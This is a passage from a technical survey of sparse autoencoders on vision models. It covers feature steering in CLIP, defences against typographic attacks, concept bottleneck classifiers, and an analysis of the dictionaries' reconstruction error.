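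These are also the best results from many attempts. Joseph and colleagues tried up to five SAEs at each of twelve layers and reported the one that did best on the test images. For CelebA, this selection doesn't explain the improvement. Worst-group accuracy rose in 40 of the 58 combinations and fell in none, and at layer 7 all five SAEs reached at least 80.56%. Suppressing random features never changed it under the strict rule. The Waterbirds result is much weaker. Only five of 36 combinations improved, all with the same L1-trained type of SAE, and two got worse. The SAE behind the 24.61% barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 68.81% to 68.99%. (The paper's summary table pairs the 24.61% with an overall accuracy of 71.95%, which belongs to a different SAE.)

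The choice of threshold matters a lot. With the L1-trained SAE at layer 9, the strict rule gave 92.92% overall and 78.89% for the worst CelebA group. The relaxed rule gave 94.72% and 86.67%, which is higher on both measures, even though the strict rule was supposed to maximise them. The validation images were evidently not a reliable guide to the best threshold, and suppression may work better than the strict results suggest.

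Joseph and colleagues don't say whether they kept the reconstruction error, but the random controls suggest they did. Under the strict rule, suppressing random features changed CelebA's overall accuracy by at most one image, even with TopK SAEs that miss 17% to 32% of the variance. Dropping that much of every activation should have changed more predictions.

If so, any information about hair or backgrounds in the error survived the suppression. This could explain why the Waterbirds effect is so small. A poor choice of features could also explain it, since a background of trees or water may involve many weak features. To test this, a researcher could train one linear probe to identify the background from the edited activations and another to identify it from the error alone. If the first probe did well and the second failed, the features left in place would be the likelier explanation.

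### Making CLIP ignore written words

CLIP can read text in images, so if someone writes "tiger" across a photograph of something else, CLIP may classify the photograph as a tiger. To defend against such typographic attacks, Joseph and colleagues compared feature strengths on ordinary images with strengths on the same images with added words. They then suppressed the 495 features (1% of the dictionary) they found through this comparison and a search for similar directions. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

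They compared their method with Defense-Prefix, which learns a token to put before the class name in CLIP's text input. The figures are percentages of correct answers on three sets of attacked images.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| SAE suppression | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Joseph and colleagues describe the result as state of the art, but SAE suppression alone beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one point. It trails by one point on RTA-100 and four on Disentangling. Combining the two methods works at least as well as either alone on every benchmark, and beats Defense-Prefix by five points on Disentangling. That makes sense because Defense-Prefix changes the text encoder's input, while SAE suppression changes the image encoder.

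More recent defences intervene on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. *Dyslexify* (2025) switches off a few late heads that carry written text to the class token, without fine-tuning. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) find such heads by training a separate sparse dictionary on each head's output and looking for features that respond to text. They then redirect the class token's attention in those heads from the patches to itself.

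Averaged over five CLIP models, one version of this method raised accuracy from 55.1% to 70.8% on RTA-100, from 45.6% to 75.8% on Disentangling and from 55.1% to 71.6% on PAINT. Defense-Prefix reached 63.6%, 67.8% and 67.8%, respectively, on the same models. The SAE method lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that SAE steering levels off at about the performance of Defense-Prefix, but they inferred this from published scores and didn't rerun the SAE method on their models.

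Intervening on heads plausibly works better because redirecting a head's attention blocks all the information it would have taken from the patches, whether or not a dictionary has a feature for it. Suppressing features leaves the reconstruction error in place, and that error may still contain some of the written word. An attacker could also exploit this error by designing an image whose text shows up mainly in directions the SAE misses. *Dyslexify* raises a similar concern about its own defence, since an attack could be designed to increase the attention of the relevant heads. Published tests use fixed sets of attacked images, so they don't measure resistance to attacks designed to get around a specific defence.

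### Removing blue feathers and sand

Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's class token to recognise 200 bird species, with 79.9% accuracy, then suppressed individual features from a patch SAE. Suppressing a "blue feathers" feature changed the prediction for a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a feature for yellow feathers changed the prediction for a tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. For a Canada warbler, the prediction changed to Wilson's warbler when they suppressed a feature for the black necklace on its chest.

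These changes are more informative than a drop in accuracy because the new species differs from the old one in the property the feature seems to represent. They also show that changing a dictionary feature can have a specific effect on the output while the rest of the activation, including the error, stays the same.

For segmentation, Stevens and colleagues edited DINOv2's patch tokens just before its final layer. Suppressing a "sand" feature changed the labels on a beach to "earth, ground" and "water", while the rest of the scene kept its labels. They did the same with features for paintings, toilets, beds and cars. Suppressing the "car" feature also removed a van, so the feature covers more than cars.

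They take the unchanged surroundings as evidence that the features are functionally independent, but this result follows partly from how the edit works. If "sand" has strength zero on a patch of sky, setting it to zero everywhere doesn't change the sky token. The sky's label could then change only through the final layer's attention step. The unchanged surroundings also depend on keeping the reconstruction error, since decoding without it would have altered every patch. A stricter test of independence would suppress one of two features that are active on the same patch, such as sand and a shadow on the sand, and check whether the other property remains.

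The evidence is a set of selected examples that people found with an interactive tool. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that finding useful features still takes manual exploration. They don't report how often suppression fails or what happens with random features of similar strength, so the examples show that precise edits are possible but not how common they are.

### Fine-tuning CLIP without changing the error

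A dictionary can also guide training. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet improves its accuracy there but often makes it less reliable on other kinds of images. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, try to prevent this with a method called SAE-FT. They train a TopK SAE on the original model's image vectors, freeze it, and add two penalties to the fine-tuning loss. One discourages features that were inactive on the same image in the original model. The other is

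$$\big\|\Delta x - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta f\big\|_2^2$$

where $\Delta x$ is the change in the image vector and $\Delta f$ is the change in the feature strengths. Morelli and colleagues describe this penalty as keeping changes within the span of the dictionary. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions usually spans the whole space, however, so that can't be quite what it does. Writing each vector as its reconstruction plus its error gives

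$$\Delta x - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta f = (x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}}) - (\hat{x}_{\text{new}} - \hat{x}_{\text{old}}) = e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}$$

The penalty discourages any change in the reconstruction error. It applies the same principle as the error-keeping edit, except that training sets the new feature strengths.

The table compares this with plain fine-tuning, WiSE-FT (which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models), and an L2 penalty on $\|\Delta x\|^2$. The FVU and the percentage of features preserved come from the original model's SAE. The last column is the average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet. The accuracies for plain fine-tuning and WiSE-FT come from earlier papers.

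| Model | FVU | Features preserved (%) | ImageNet (%) | Shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.22 | 100 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.28 | 19 | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.65 | 43 | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| L2 penalty | 0.23 | 67 | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 0.25 | 78 | 82.9 | 64.6 |

After plain fine-tuning, the old dictionary reconstructs image vectors worse than always predicting their mean would. Anyone who interprets or steers a fine-tuned model with the original model's SAE should check for this first. Both penalties prevent this, and their accuracies are almost identical. Morelli and colleagues describe the improvement over a direct penalty on the change as marginal. Most of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the image vectors close to the originals, which doesn't require a dictionary.

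SAE-FT did better on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, which the original CLIP classifies poorly. On shifted data, it scored 38.1 in macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class), compared with 34.7 for the L2 penalty. The standard deviation over three runs was 1.6, so confirming this advantage would take more runs. The two methods tied on a set of satellite images.

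The dictionary is more useful for seeing what the training changed. The original CLIP had mistaken a pirate ship for a schooner, another type of sailing ship. After SAE-FT, the "schooner" feature was still active on the image but weaker, and the "pirate ship" feature had become stronger than it.

### Steering image generators through CLIP

Some image generators take a CLIP image embedding as input (see *Case study: Interpreting, manipulating and controlling CLIP*), so changing a feature in the embedding changes the picture. Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, found features for golden retrievers, pairs of things, image borders and styles. The edited pictures remained coherent, and several edits could be combined to move a subject into another image or add one property of a style. *Concept Steerers* (2025) suppresses unsafe content in generated images by passing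 the embedding of an unwanted concept through an SAE and steering with the decoded features. Steering with the original embedding instead did not fully suppress the content and often made the images worse. In this case, steering may work better without the part of the embedding that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Strong edits and the choice of features

Suppressing a feature and amplifying it carry different risks. Most features have strength zero on most inputs, so setting one to zero gives it a value the model has often encountered, even if the combination with the other features is unusual. Raising a feature's strength to 150 probably takes the activation far outside the range the later layers learned to handle. Joseph and colleagues mention this as one possible reason many features had little effect or spread probability over hundreds of words. There is also a geometric argument that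 moving an activation in a straight line takes it outside the region of normal activations.

Dictionary directions may tolerate stronger edits than raw gradients do. Gu and colleagues changed a class-token feature in DINOv3 by editing patch tokens, either along the raw gradient or along a combination of patch-feature directions, with the same total edit size for both. The decoded images collapsed once gradient edits exceeded 1% of the patch tokens' overall length, whereas the feature's response to dictionary edits kept rising until about 20%. Even so, the class-token feature moved in the intended direction in only 87.0% of these edits, and its response increased steadily with edit strength in only 73.9% of the test series.

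Increasing the steering strength doesn't always help, either. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered image generators with single features and measured the change inside and outside the region they wanted to edit. In one example with a red dress, doubling the strength made the dress no redder but nearly doubled the unwanted change elsewhere. They picked the best strength for each of their 1,000 test cases after seeing the results, so their average scores are higher than a user with one fixed setting should expect.

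A further difficulty is knowing which features to change. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) amplifies all of an image's active features at once to improve CLIP's classification without labels. If the edit multiplies every feature by the same $\gamma$, it comes to

$$x' = x + (\gamma - 1)\,(\hat{x} - b_{\text{dec}})$$

This makes the reconstructed part larger relative to the error, so reconstruction quality matters again even though the error is still there. *Beyond Interpretability* reports that steering can lower accuracy when the SAE reconstructs the target images poorly. A version given the task-relevant features did better, and the paper concludes that the main obstacle is selecting useful features rather than a lack of them. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that deletes features that are hard to interpret or steer. This worsens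 the reconstruction, so the method also trains a set of user-specified concepts to recover what was lost.

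## How much accuracy do classifiers built on dictionary features lose?

A concept bottleneck is a classifier that can use only a fixed set of named concepts. The first part of the model turns an image into a list of concept strengths $c$, such as 0.9 for "feathers" and 0 for "wheels". The second part, usually linear, computes the class scores from that list alone:

$$s = Wc + b$$

Information missing from $c$ can't affect the decision. If an unrestricted classifier on the same activations is more accurate, the difference in accuracy is an estimate of how much task information the concepts lost. Olson and colleagues had already used a similar design when they trained classifiers on SAE codes, but their features had no names.

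### Discover-then-Name

In earlier concept bottlenecks, people or a language model chose the concepts in advance, so the network might not be able to detect them. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) instead found the concepts first and named them afterwards. It trained an L1 SAE on CLIP's image vectors for the photographs in CC3M. For CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers, the SAE had 8,192 features.

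They then named each feature after the nearest text vector. With $d_k$ for the direction of feature $k$ and $T(v)$ for CLIP's text vector of the word $v$, the name is

$$\text{name}_k = \arg\max_v \cos\big(d_k, T(v)\big)$$

where $v$ ranges over the 20,000 most common English words. Finally, they froze the SAE and trained a linear classifier on the feature strengths for each dataset, with an L1 penalty that encourages each class to depend on few features. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of a linear probe on the same encoder. Places365 contains scenes, and CIFAR-10 resembles CIFAR-100 but has only ten classes.

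| Encoder | Classifier | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Linear probe | 73.3 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 70.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Bottleneck | 72.9 | 53.5 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Linear probe | 80.2 | 55.1 | 96.2 | 83.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Bottleneck | 79.5 | 55.1 | 96.0 | 82.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | Linear probe | 83.9 | 55.6 | 98.0 | 87.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | Bottleneck | 83.6 | 55.6 | 98.1 | 86.0 |

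The bottleneck loses at most 2.8 points of accuracy, and none on Places365. Places365 is probably the fairest comparison, because Rao and colleagues seem to have trained that probe themselves and took the other probe figures from Radford and colleagues. Part of the CIFAR-100 gap comes from using one SAE for every dataset. When Rao and colleagues chose the SAE separately for each dataset, the ViT-L/14 bottleneck reached 87.4% on CIFAR-100, almost matching the probe.

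### Recent bottlenecks and the number of concepts they use

A bottleneck can be accurate by adding up hundreds of small contributions, but this makes its decisions hard to explain. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, therefore compared bottlenecks at the same number of contributing concepts (NCC). A concept's contribution to a class score is its strength times its weight. The NCC is the average number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the total absolute contribution.

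The paper's own method, M-CBM, trains an SAE on a network that has already learned the task. GPT-4.1 names each feature from images that do and don't activate it, then marks the concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images. A new layer learns to predict these marks, and a sparse linear classifier uses the predictions. The table gives accuracy in percent on CUB (bird species), ISIC 2018 (seven types of skin lesion) and ImageNet. "Average" is the mean over six NCC levels from 5 to 30.

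| Classifier | CUB | ISIC 2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| M-CBM, NCC of 5 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| M-CBM, average | 74.2 | 75.5 | 73.6 |
| Discover-then-Name (CLIP-B/16), NCC of 5 | 48.1 | 43.9 | 60.2 |
| Discover-then-Name (CLIP-B/16), average | 66.2 | 56.1 | 70.0 |

The two methods use different networks, so the table doesn't compare them fairly, but it does show how much Discover-then-Name depends on small contributions. It reached 79.5% on ImageNet in Rao and colleagues' test but only 60.2% with about five concepts per class score. M-CBM's losses are smaller, but they don't directly measure what its SAE missed, because its concept layer takes the network's original features as input and so isn't limited by the SAE's reconstruction error.

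The classifier in *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) averaged 87.0% accuracy over 11 datasets, 0.4 points below a linear probe. The method uses an SAE only to suggest concepts. A language model writes short descriptions of the images that activate each feature most strongly, and an algorithm selects descriptions whose CLIP text vectors together reproduce the image vectors well. The method then approximates each image vector as a weighted sum of these text vectors, discards the remainder and trains a linear classifier on the sum.

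However, the sum has at least 650 non-zero weights. CLIP-L/14's shared space has 768 dimensions and the selected text vectors are linearly independent, so 768 of them would reproduce any image vector exactly. Zero-shot accuracy is also almost the same for the sums and the original vectors (69.7% for both). The classifier is therefore close to an ordinary linear probe written in different coordinates, and its small accuracy gap is weak evidence that a short list of concepts would be enough. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, accuracy nearly levelled off at 300 concepts.

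Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) report a more impressive result in *AnyBottle*. Across six image datasets, their bottlenecks use an average of 145 concepts and are 0.4 points less accurate than an unrestricted classifier. They start with an SAE trained on patch tokens and a "teacher", a small neural network trained on the average of each image's patch tokens. They then add concepts one at a time, looking for features on patches that the teacher relies on but the bottleneck does not. When they chose concepts at random instead, the bottlenecks used 231 concepts and were 2.1 points less accurate than the unrestricted classifier.

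The bottleneck could still be more accurate than the teacher, because the teacher receives the average over patches and the bottleneck receives each feature's maximum. A small detail on one patch almost disappears in the average but keeps its full strength in the maximum, so the bottleneck may recover some of what the dictionary loses. Stammer and colleagues also fine-tune the SAE so that the teacher's predictions on the reconstructed activations stay similar to those on the originals. Fine-tuning helped most on skin lesions and flower species, which suggests that the general-purpose dictionary had missed details those tasks need.

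### Adding a path around the concepts

Some researchers accept that the concepts are incomplete and add a second, uninterpreted path. As Gong and colleagues recount, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou did this with the post-hoc concept bottleneck, which they built on an already trained network. The hybrid version adds a direct connection $R$ from the activation $x$ to the class scores:

$$s = Wc + b + Rx$$

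In residual fitting, the researcher first trains $W$ and $b$, then freezes them and trains $R$ to correct the remaining mistakes. In a post-hoc bottleneck, the concept scores are linear in $x$, so $R$ can turn the sum into any linear classifier on $x$. High accuracy in the hybrid is therefore not evidence that the concepts are good, and the useful measurement is how much accuracy improves when $R$ is added.

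A concept bottleneck can score well below a linear probe. In Gong and colleagues' comparison on CLIP's ResNet-50, the plain post-hoc bottleneck scored 84.5% on CIFAR-10, 56.0% on CIFAR-100 and 63.6% on CUB, while a linear probe scored 88.8%, 70.1% and 72.1%. If a second, uninterpreted path closed these gaps, that would show that the concepts had left out useful information, but not what that information was. Res-CBM adds new concepts instead of such a path. It averaged 83.4% over the 11 datasets, four points below the probe.

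With an SAE, the gain from adding a second path, $Rx$, would overstate what the dictionary missed. Like the output of any linear probe, $Rx$ combines a contribution from the features with one from the reconstruction error, $Re$. The features' contribution only reweights what the bottleneck already has, so a researcher should add $Re$ rather than $Rx$ to measure what the error contributes.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a related test. They trained a probe on CLIP's original vectors, then removed the reconstruction error from its input. With 64 active features and an FVU of 0.172, the probe kept its prediction on 93.0% of ImageNet images. With 256 active features and an FVU of 0.011, it kept 98.7%. Removing the error therefore can't have lowered accuracy by more than 7.0 points in the first case and 1.3 in the second.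 The images came from ImageNet's training set. A trained probe is probably more confident on those than on new images, so more predictions might change on new ones.

Adding a direct connection from $x$ to the classifier also makes a bottleneck harder to correct. Rao and colleagues trained a bottleneck with five concepts per class on a version of Waterbirds in which every training photograph shows a land bird on land or a water bird on water. When they deleted the concepts that weren't about birds, such as "forest" and "beach", accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% for land birds on water and from 57.5% to 71.3% for water birds on land. Deleting a concept from this bottleneck removes its whole contribution. With a direct connection from $x$, the background could still influence the decision, as it can when steering leaves the reconstruction error in place.

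### Do the names match the features?

Nearest-text naming gives every feature a name, however poor the match. Rao and colleagues asked 22 people to judge features and their names, and found that a feature's top images had less in common when its direction was further from its word. The names also depend on the vocabulary. Two features, one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges, were both named "bridges", but became "prague" and "lisbon" when the vocabulary didn't include that word. De Santis and colleagues found that the top concepts in their Discover-then-Name bottleneck for a photograph of a great grey shrike were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea".

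The classifier never uses these names, so shuffling them would leave its accuracy unchanged. De Santis and colleagues address this by treating each name as a hypothesis. M-CBM learns its concepts from images labelled according to the names, so bad names should make it less accurate. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model that produced more generic names and poorer labels, ImageNet accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.2% to 56.8%.

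Even a concept learned from labels can have the wrong meaning. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested several bottlenecks on synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, where the true concepts are known. One bottleneck learned its concepts from the labels of an automatic object detector and classified almost every image correctly. When the researchers replaced its final classifier with the correct rule for getting from the true concepts to the class, accuracy fell to 4%, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. The learned classifier had adapted to concept scores that didn't mean what their names suggested. None of these bottlenecks used an SAE, but the same could happen in one that does.

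Stammer and colleagues propose testing a feature's name by generating or editing images and checking whether the feature responds as its name suggests. This takes too many resources for a whole dictionary but is manageable for a few dozen concepts, which a person can also review.

### Information hidden in the feature strengths

Even when a feature is named correctly, a classifier can use information in the feature's strength that the name doesn't describe. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a "dog" feature has a strength of about 2.8 on huskies and 2.1 on terriers. A linear classifier can tell the breeds apart by using this strength as the husky score and a constant 2.45 as the terrier score, but its explanation would mention only "dog".

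Leakage can be total. Schmalwasser and colleagues consider activations in a subspace of $m$ dimensions, written as $x = Uz$, and "concepts" that are random directions, with scores $c = Px$. If there are at least $m$ of them, then almost surely

$$x = U(PU)^{\dagger} c$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse. The meaningless scores determine the activation exactly, so a linear classifier on them can match any linear classifier on $x$. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with random directions approached that of the original network as their number grew. Bottlenecks with real concepts were only marginally better than the same number of random directions.

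SAEs limit this kind of leakage by setting most strengths to zero, which also discards useful information. Olson and colleagues found that classifiers on very sparse SAEs improved when they skipped the activation function and used the encoder's raw scores. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in a bottleneck without an SAE, where keeping only the strongest concept scores lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 39.7% to 25.0% at a budget of five concepts.

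One way to detect leakage is to replace the concepts with random words. On CUB, De Santis and colleagues found that M-CBM's real concepts did better than random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but about the same at 10 or more. Random words also did much better than chance at low NCC, so limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage without eliminating it. Another way to reduce leakage is to restrict concept strengths to discrete values. Stammer and colleagues found that this usually requires more concepts to reach the same accuracy, as we would expect if the exact strengths had been carrying extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead trains the model to predict each internal representation from its concept, which discourages the representation from encoding anything beyond the concept.

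Leakage is a serious problem for explanations, but less so for measuring what a dictionary loses. If a classifier can separate huskies from terriers by how strongly the "dog" feature activates, the SAE has preserved that difference, even though no feature name describes it. High accuracy on continuous feature strengths is therefore evidence that the features retain the information needed for classification, but not that the named concepts are sufficient.

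### Fine-grained and coarse datasets

If a dictionary loses fine detail, classifiers built on it should lose the most accuracy on classes that differ only in such detail. In Gong and colleagues' comparison on CLIP's ResNet-50, Discover-then-Name trailed the linear probe by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.6 on CIFAR-100 and 3.8 on the bird dataset CUB. Rao and colleagues had already noted that the SAE in Discover-then-Name, trained on varied web photographs, lacked fine-grained concepts such as the body parts of birds.

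Gong and colleagues' own method doesn't show the same pattern. These are its results with CLIP-L/14, in percent:

| Dataset | Classes | Linear probe | Bottleneck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | general | 83.90 | 84.48 | +0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | general | 98.10 | 98.05 | −0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | general | 87.48 | 87.27 | −0.21 |
| UCF-101 | human actions | 90.67 | 90.38 | −0.29 |
| DTD | textures | 81.68 | 81.44 | −0.24 |
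| Food-101 | dishes | 93.17 | 93.16 | −0.01 |
| Flowers-102 | flower species | 99.45 | 99.39 | −0.06 |
| CUB | bird species | 84.54 | 84.80 | +0.26 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | aircraft models | 64.03 | 62.95 | −1.08 |
| HAM10000 | skin lesions | 83.18 | 81.39 | −1.79 |
| RESISC45 | satellite scenes | 94.98 | 93.31 | −1.67 |

The bottleneck loses the most accuracy on aircraft, skin lesions and satellite scenes, which are specialised subjects but not all fine-grained. It loses very little on textures and beats the probe on birds. But with at least 650 weights per image, the method was unlikely to lose much on any dataset. The probe also used CLIP's features before their projection into the shared space, so the projection may explain some of the differences.

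How well the dictionary suits the subject may matter more than how similar the classes are. M-CBM's SAE for birds came from a network trained on birds, and at an NCC of 5 it lost 3.0 points on CUB, compared with 4.0 on ImageNet. In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on DINOv2 activations from a large collection of insect photographs and found features for individual body parts, such as the legs. They used the features to generate written descriptions of each species' traits, not to build a bottleneck. But their results suggest that bird parts are missing from Rao and colleagues' dictionary more because of its training data than because SAEs can't represent such detail.

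## Why do dictionaries leave an error, and could better ones remove it?

Some of the error comes from how researchers train SAEs, and better training can remove it. The rest may come from activations that aren't sums of a few directions, in which case no SAE of the usual kind will remove it. Researchers can often tell these causes apart by changing one part of an SAE at a time and measuring the error again.

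### Telling the causes apart

An L1 penalty weakens every active feature, so part of the error points the same way as the reconstruction. Multiplying $\hat{x}$ by a constant slightly above one should then lower the error. It isn't enough to find that reconstructions are shorter than activations, because they should be. When an SAE sets its strengths well, the error is on average at right angles to the reconstruction, and Pythagoras gives

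$$\|\hat{x}\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - \|e\|^2$$

An SAE that misses 20% of the squared length therefore produces reconstructions about $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ times as long as the activations, even without shrinkage. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models were about 10% shorter than the activations. They discuss this as possible shrinkage, but an unbiased SAE could produce the same figure.

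If features are missing because of the limit on active features, raising the limit should bring them back, as it did with the fur texture in the toy example. Raising the limit can't recover a feature that the dictionary never learned. A larger dictionary trained on more images might learn it, though the average error would hardly change if the feature is rare.

The encoder can also choose badly from a good dictionary. Suppose the toy dictionary had one more entry, A′ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), which is nearly the same as A. On the activation $(2, 2, 1)$, A and A′ both score 2.8 and B scores 1. With $k = 2$, an encoder that uses these scores picks A and A′. With the best possible strengths, those two produce $(2, 2, 0)$, which misses 11% of the squared length. A and B together would miss 1.8%. A trained encoder can learn to avoid common mistakes of this kind, but it has to do so in one linear step.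 To measure how much error the encoder adds, researchers can freeze the decoder and use a slower algorithm to search for better strengths.

If none of these changes brings the error near zero, the activations may contain something that a sparse sum can't express. Engels and colleagues describe a sign of this in Gao and colleagues' work on language models, where the error follows a curve that levels off above zero as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues speculated that the remainder might be denser structure, such as Gaussian noise. But if the number of active features stays fixed while the dictionary grows, that limit could also keep the error above zero.

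### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tried to split the error without knowing its causes. They collected about 247,000 token activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, ran them through existing SAEs, and used 150,000 of them to fit the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation:

$$B = \arg\min_{B'} \; \mathbb{E}\,\|B'x - e\|^2$$

They measured $R^2$, the share of the error's variance that $Bx$ predicts, on the remaining activations. They call $Bx$ the linear error and $e - Bx$ the nonlinear error.

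Some predictability is guaranteed, since the error is part of the activation. A simplified case shows how much. Suppose the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, and errors along the activations' different principal directions are uncorrelated with each other. Let direction $i$ have variance $v_i$, of which the SAE misses a share $m_i$. The best linear guess at the error in that direction is $m_i$ times the activation's component there, which gives

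$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_i m_i^2\, v_i}{\sum_i m_i\, v_i}$$

If the SAE misses 20% of the variance in every direction, its FVU is 0.2 and $R^2$ is also 0.2. If it instead perfectly reconstructs the directions that hold 80% of the variance and misses the others completely, the FVU is still 0.2, but $R^2$ is 1. So an $R^2$ well above the FVU means the SAE captures almost none of the variance in some directions. We can conclude very little from an $R^2$ close to the FVU.

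Engels and colleagues say that about half of the error vector is predictable, but $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The lowest values would be unremarkable for an SAE that misses 15% of the variance. At 72%, the SAE would be missing most of the variance in the directions where its error is concentrated. Undoing shrinkage can't explain this, because if $B$ only made up for weak reconstructions, its predictions would point the same way as the activations, with a cosine near 1. The actual cosine was about 0.5.

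The size of the error was easier to predict. A linear probe on the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in $\|e\|^2$ across tokens. (The paper's abstract says over 90% of the error's "norm", which refers to this variance, not to 90% of the error's length.) Unlearned features could produce this result. Suppose the missing part consists of perpendicular features $y_i$, each either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$. The squared length of the error is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features that are on, and a probe with weights $\sum_i s_i y_i$ predicts that sum exactly.

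But the probe would also succeed if the SAE did badly on some recognisable kind of input, such as patches in the middle of an image. Engels and colleagues did rule out several easy explanations. In all but the first few layers, the token's identity, the number of active features, the activation's length and the model's loss each predicted the error's size much less well than the full activation did.

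### What the linear and nonlinear parts might contain

To interpret the split, Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense remainder. If the SAE has learned the first $m$ of $n$ features, and $\hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i$ is its version of the true contribution $w_i y_i$, then

$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} w_i y_i}_{\text{unlearned features}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense remainder}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \big(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\big)}_{\text{errors on learned features}}$$

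A linear map can detect a feature the SAE never learned if that feature's direction is distinct from the others, but it can't easily predict errors on learned features, because those errors depend on which features the encoder activated. If the SAE always ignored a faint texture, that texture would be part of the linear error. If the SAE captured the texture on plain patches but missed it on crowded ones, much of the resulting error would be nonlinear.

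This fits how the two parts change with dictionary size. The nonlinear part's share of the activation variance is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = (1 - R^2)\,\text{FVU}$$

In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features didn't change. For example, an FVU of 0.30 with an $R^2$ of 0.5 and an FVU of 0.20 with an $R^2$ of 0.25 both leave a nonlinear part of 0.15. Larger dictionaries removed linear error, and the tokens they reconstructed poorly were mostly the same as for small ones. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. It also fell when more features were active, so the limit on active features probably causes some of it.

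Engels and colleagues tested this account on artificial data. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were activations, so that they knew the true features, and added known amounts of noise before or after running the SAE again. Their estimates of the dense remainder and of the errors on learned features correlated with the noise at 0.98 and 0.90. When they built the data from random directions instead, the method failed. The estimates are therefore reliable only if real activations resemble the features that SAEs already find.

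The linear and nonlinear parts of the error also differ less than the account suggests. Engels and colleagues took one SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The new SAE for the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear error left 59%. The features of the nonlinear-error SAE were also about five points less interpretable on an automatic test. If the nonlinear part contained almost no unlearned features, we would expect a much larger gap. Each part also raised the language model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

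These results are all from language models, but the method would work on images without much change. A thousand images give 256,000 patch tokens in DINOv2-B, slightly more than Engels and colleagues used. Patches from one image resemble each other, so a researcher would have to hold out whole images for a fair test. They would also have to remove high-norm tokens, since a few very long vectors could dominate the regression. The matrix $B$ would then show which directions the SAE consistently misses, and the researcher could check whether any of them encode position or texture.

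### Slower encoders

Matching pursuit addresses the encoder's mistakes directly by choosing each feature to fit what the earlier ones left over. In the extended toy example, it picks A first, which leaves $(0.32, -0.24, 1)$. A′ now scores only 0.11 and B scores 1, so matching pursuit correctly picks B next. When directions have length one, each step lowers the squared error by exactly the square of the chosen strength, here from 9 to 1.16 to 0.16. Matching pursuit is slower than the encoder because each step has to wait for the one before.

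Engels and colleagues tried a related algorithm, gradient pursuit, on frozen dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. For each token, they allowed as many active features as the original encoder had used. The total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part hardly changed. Poor feature selection by the encoder therefore explains little of the error for those dictionaries. This result doesn't show how much matching pursuit can help when used during training, as in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, because the dictionary can then adapt to how features are picked.

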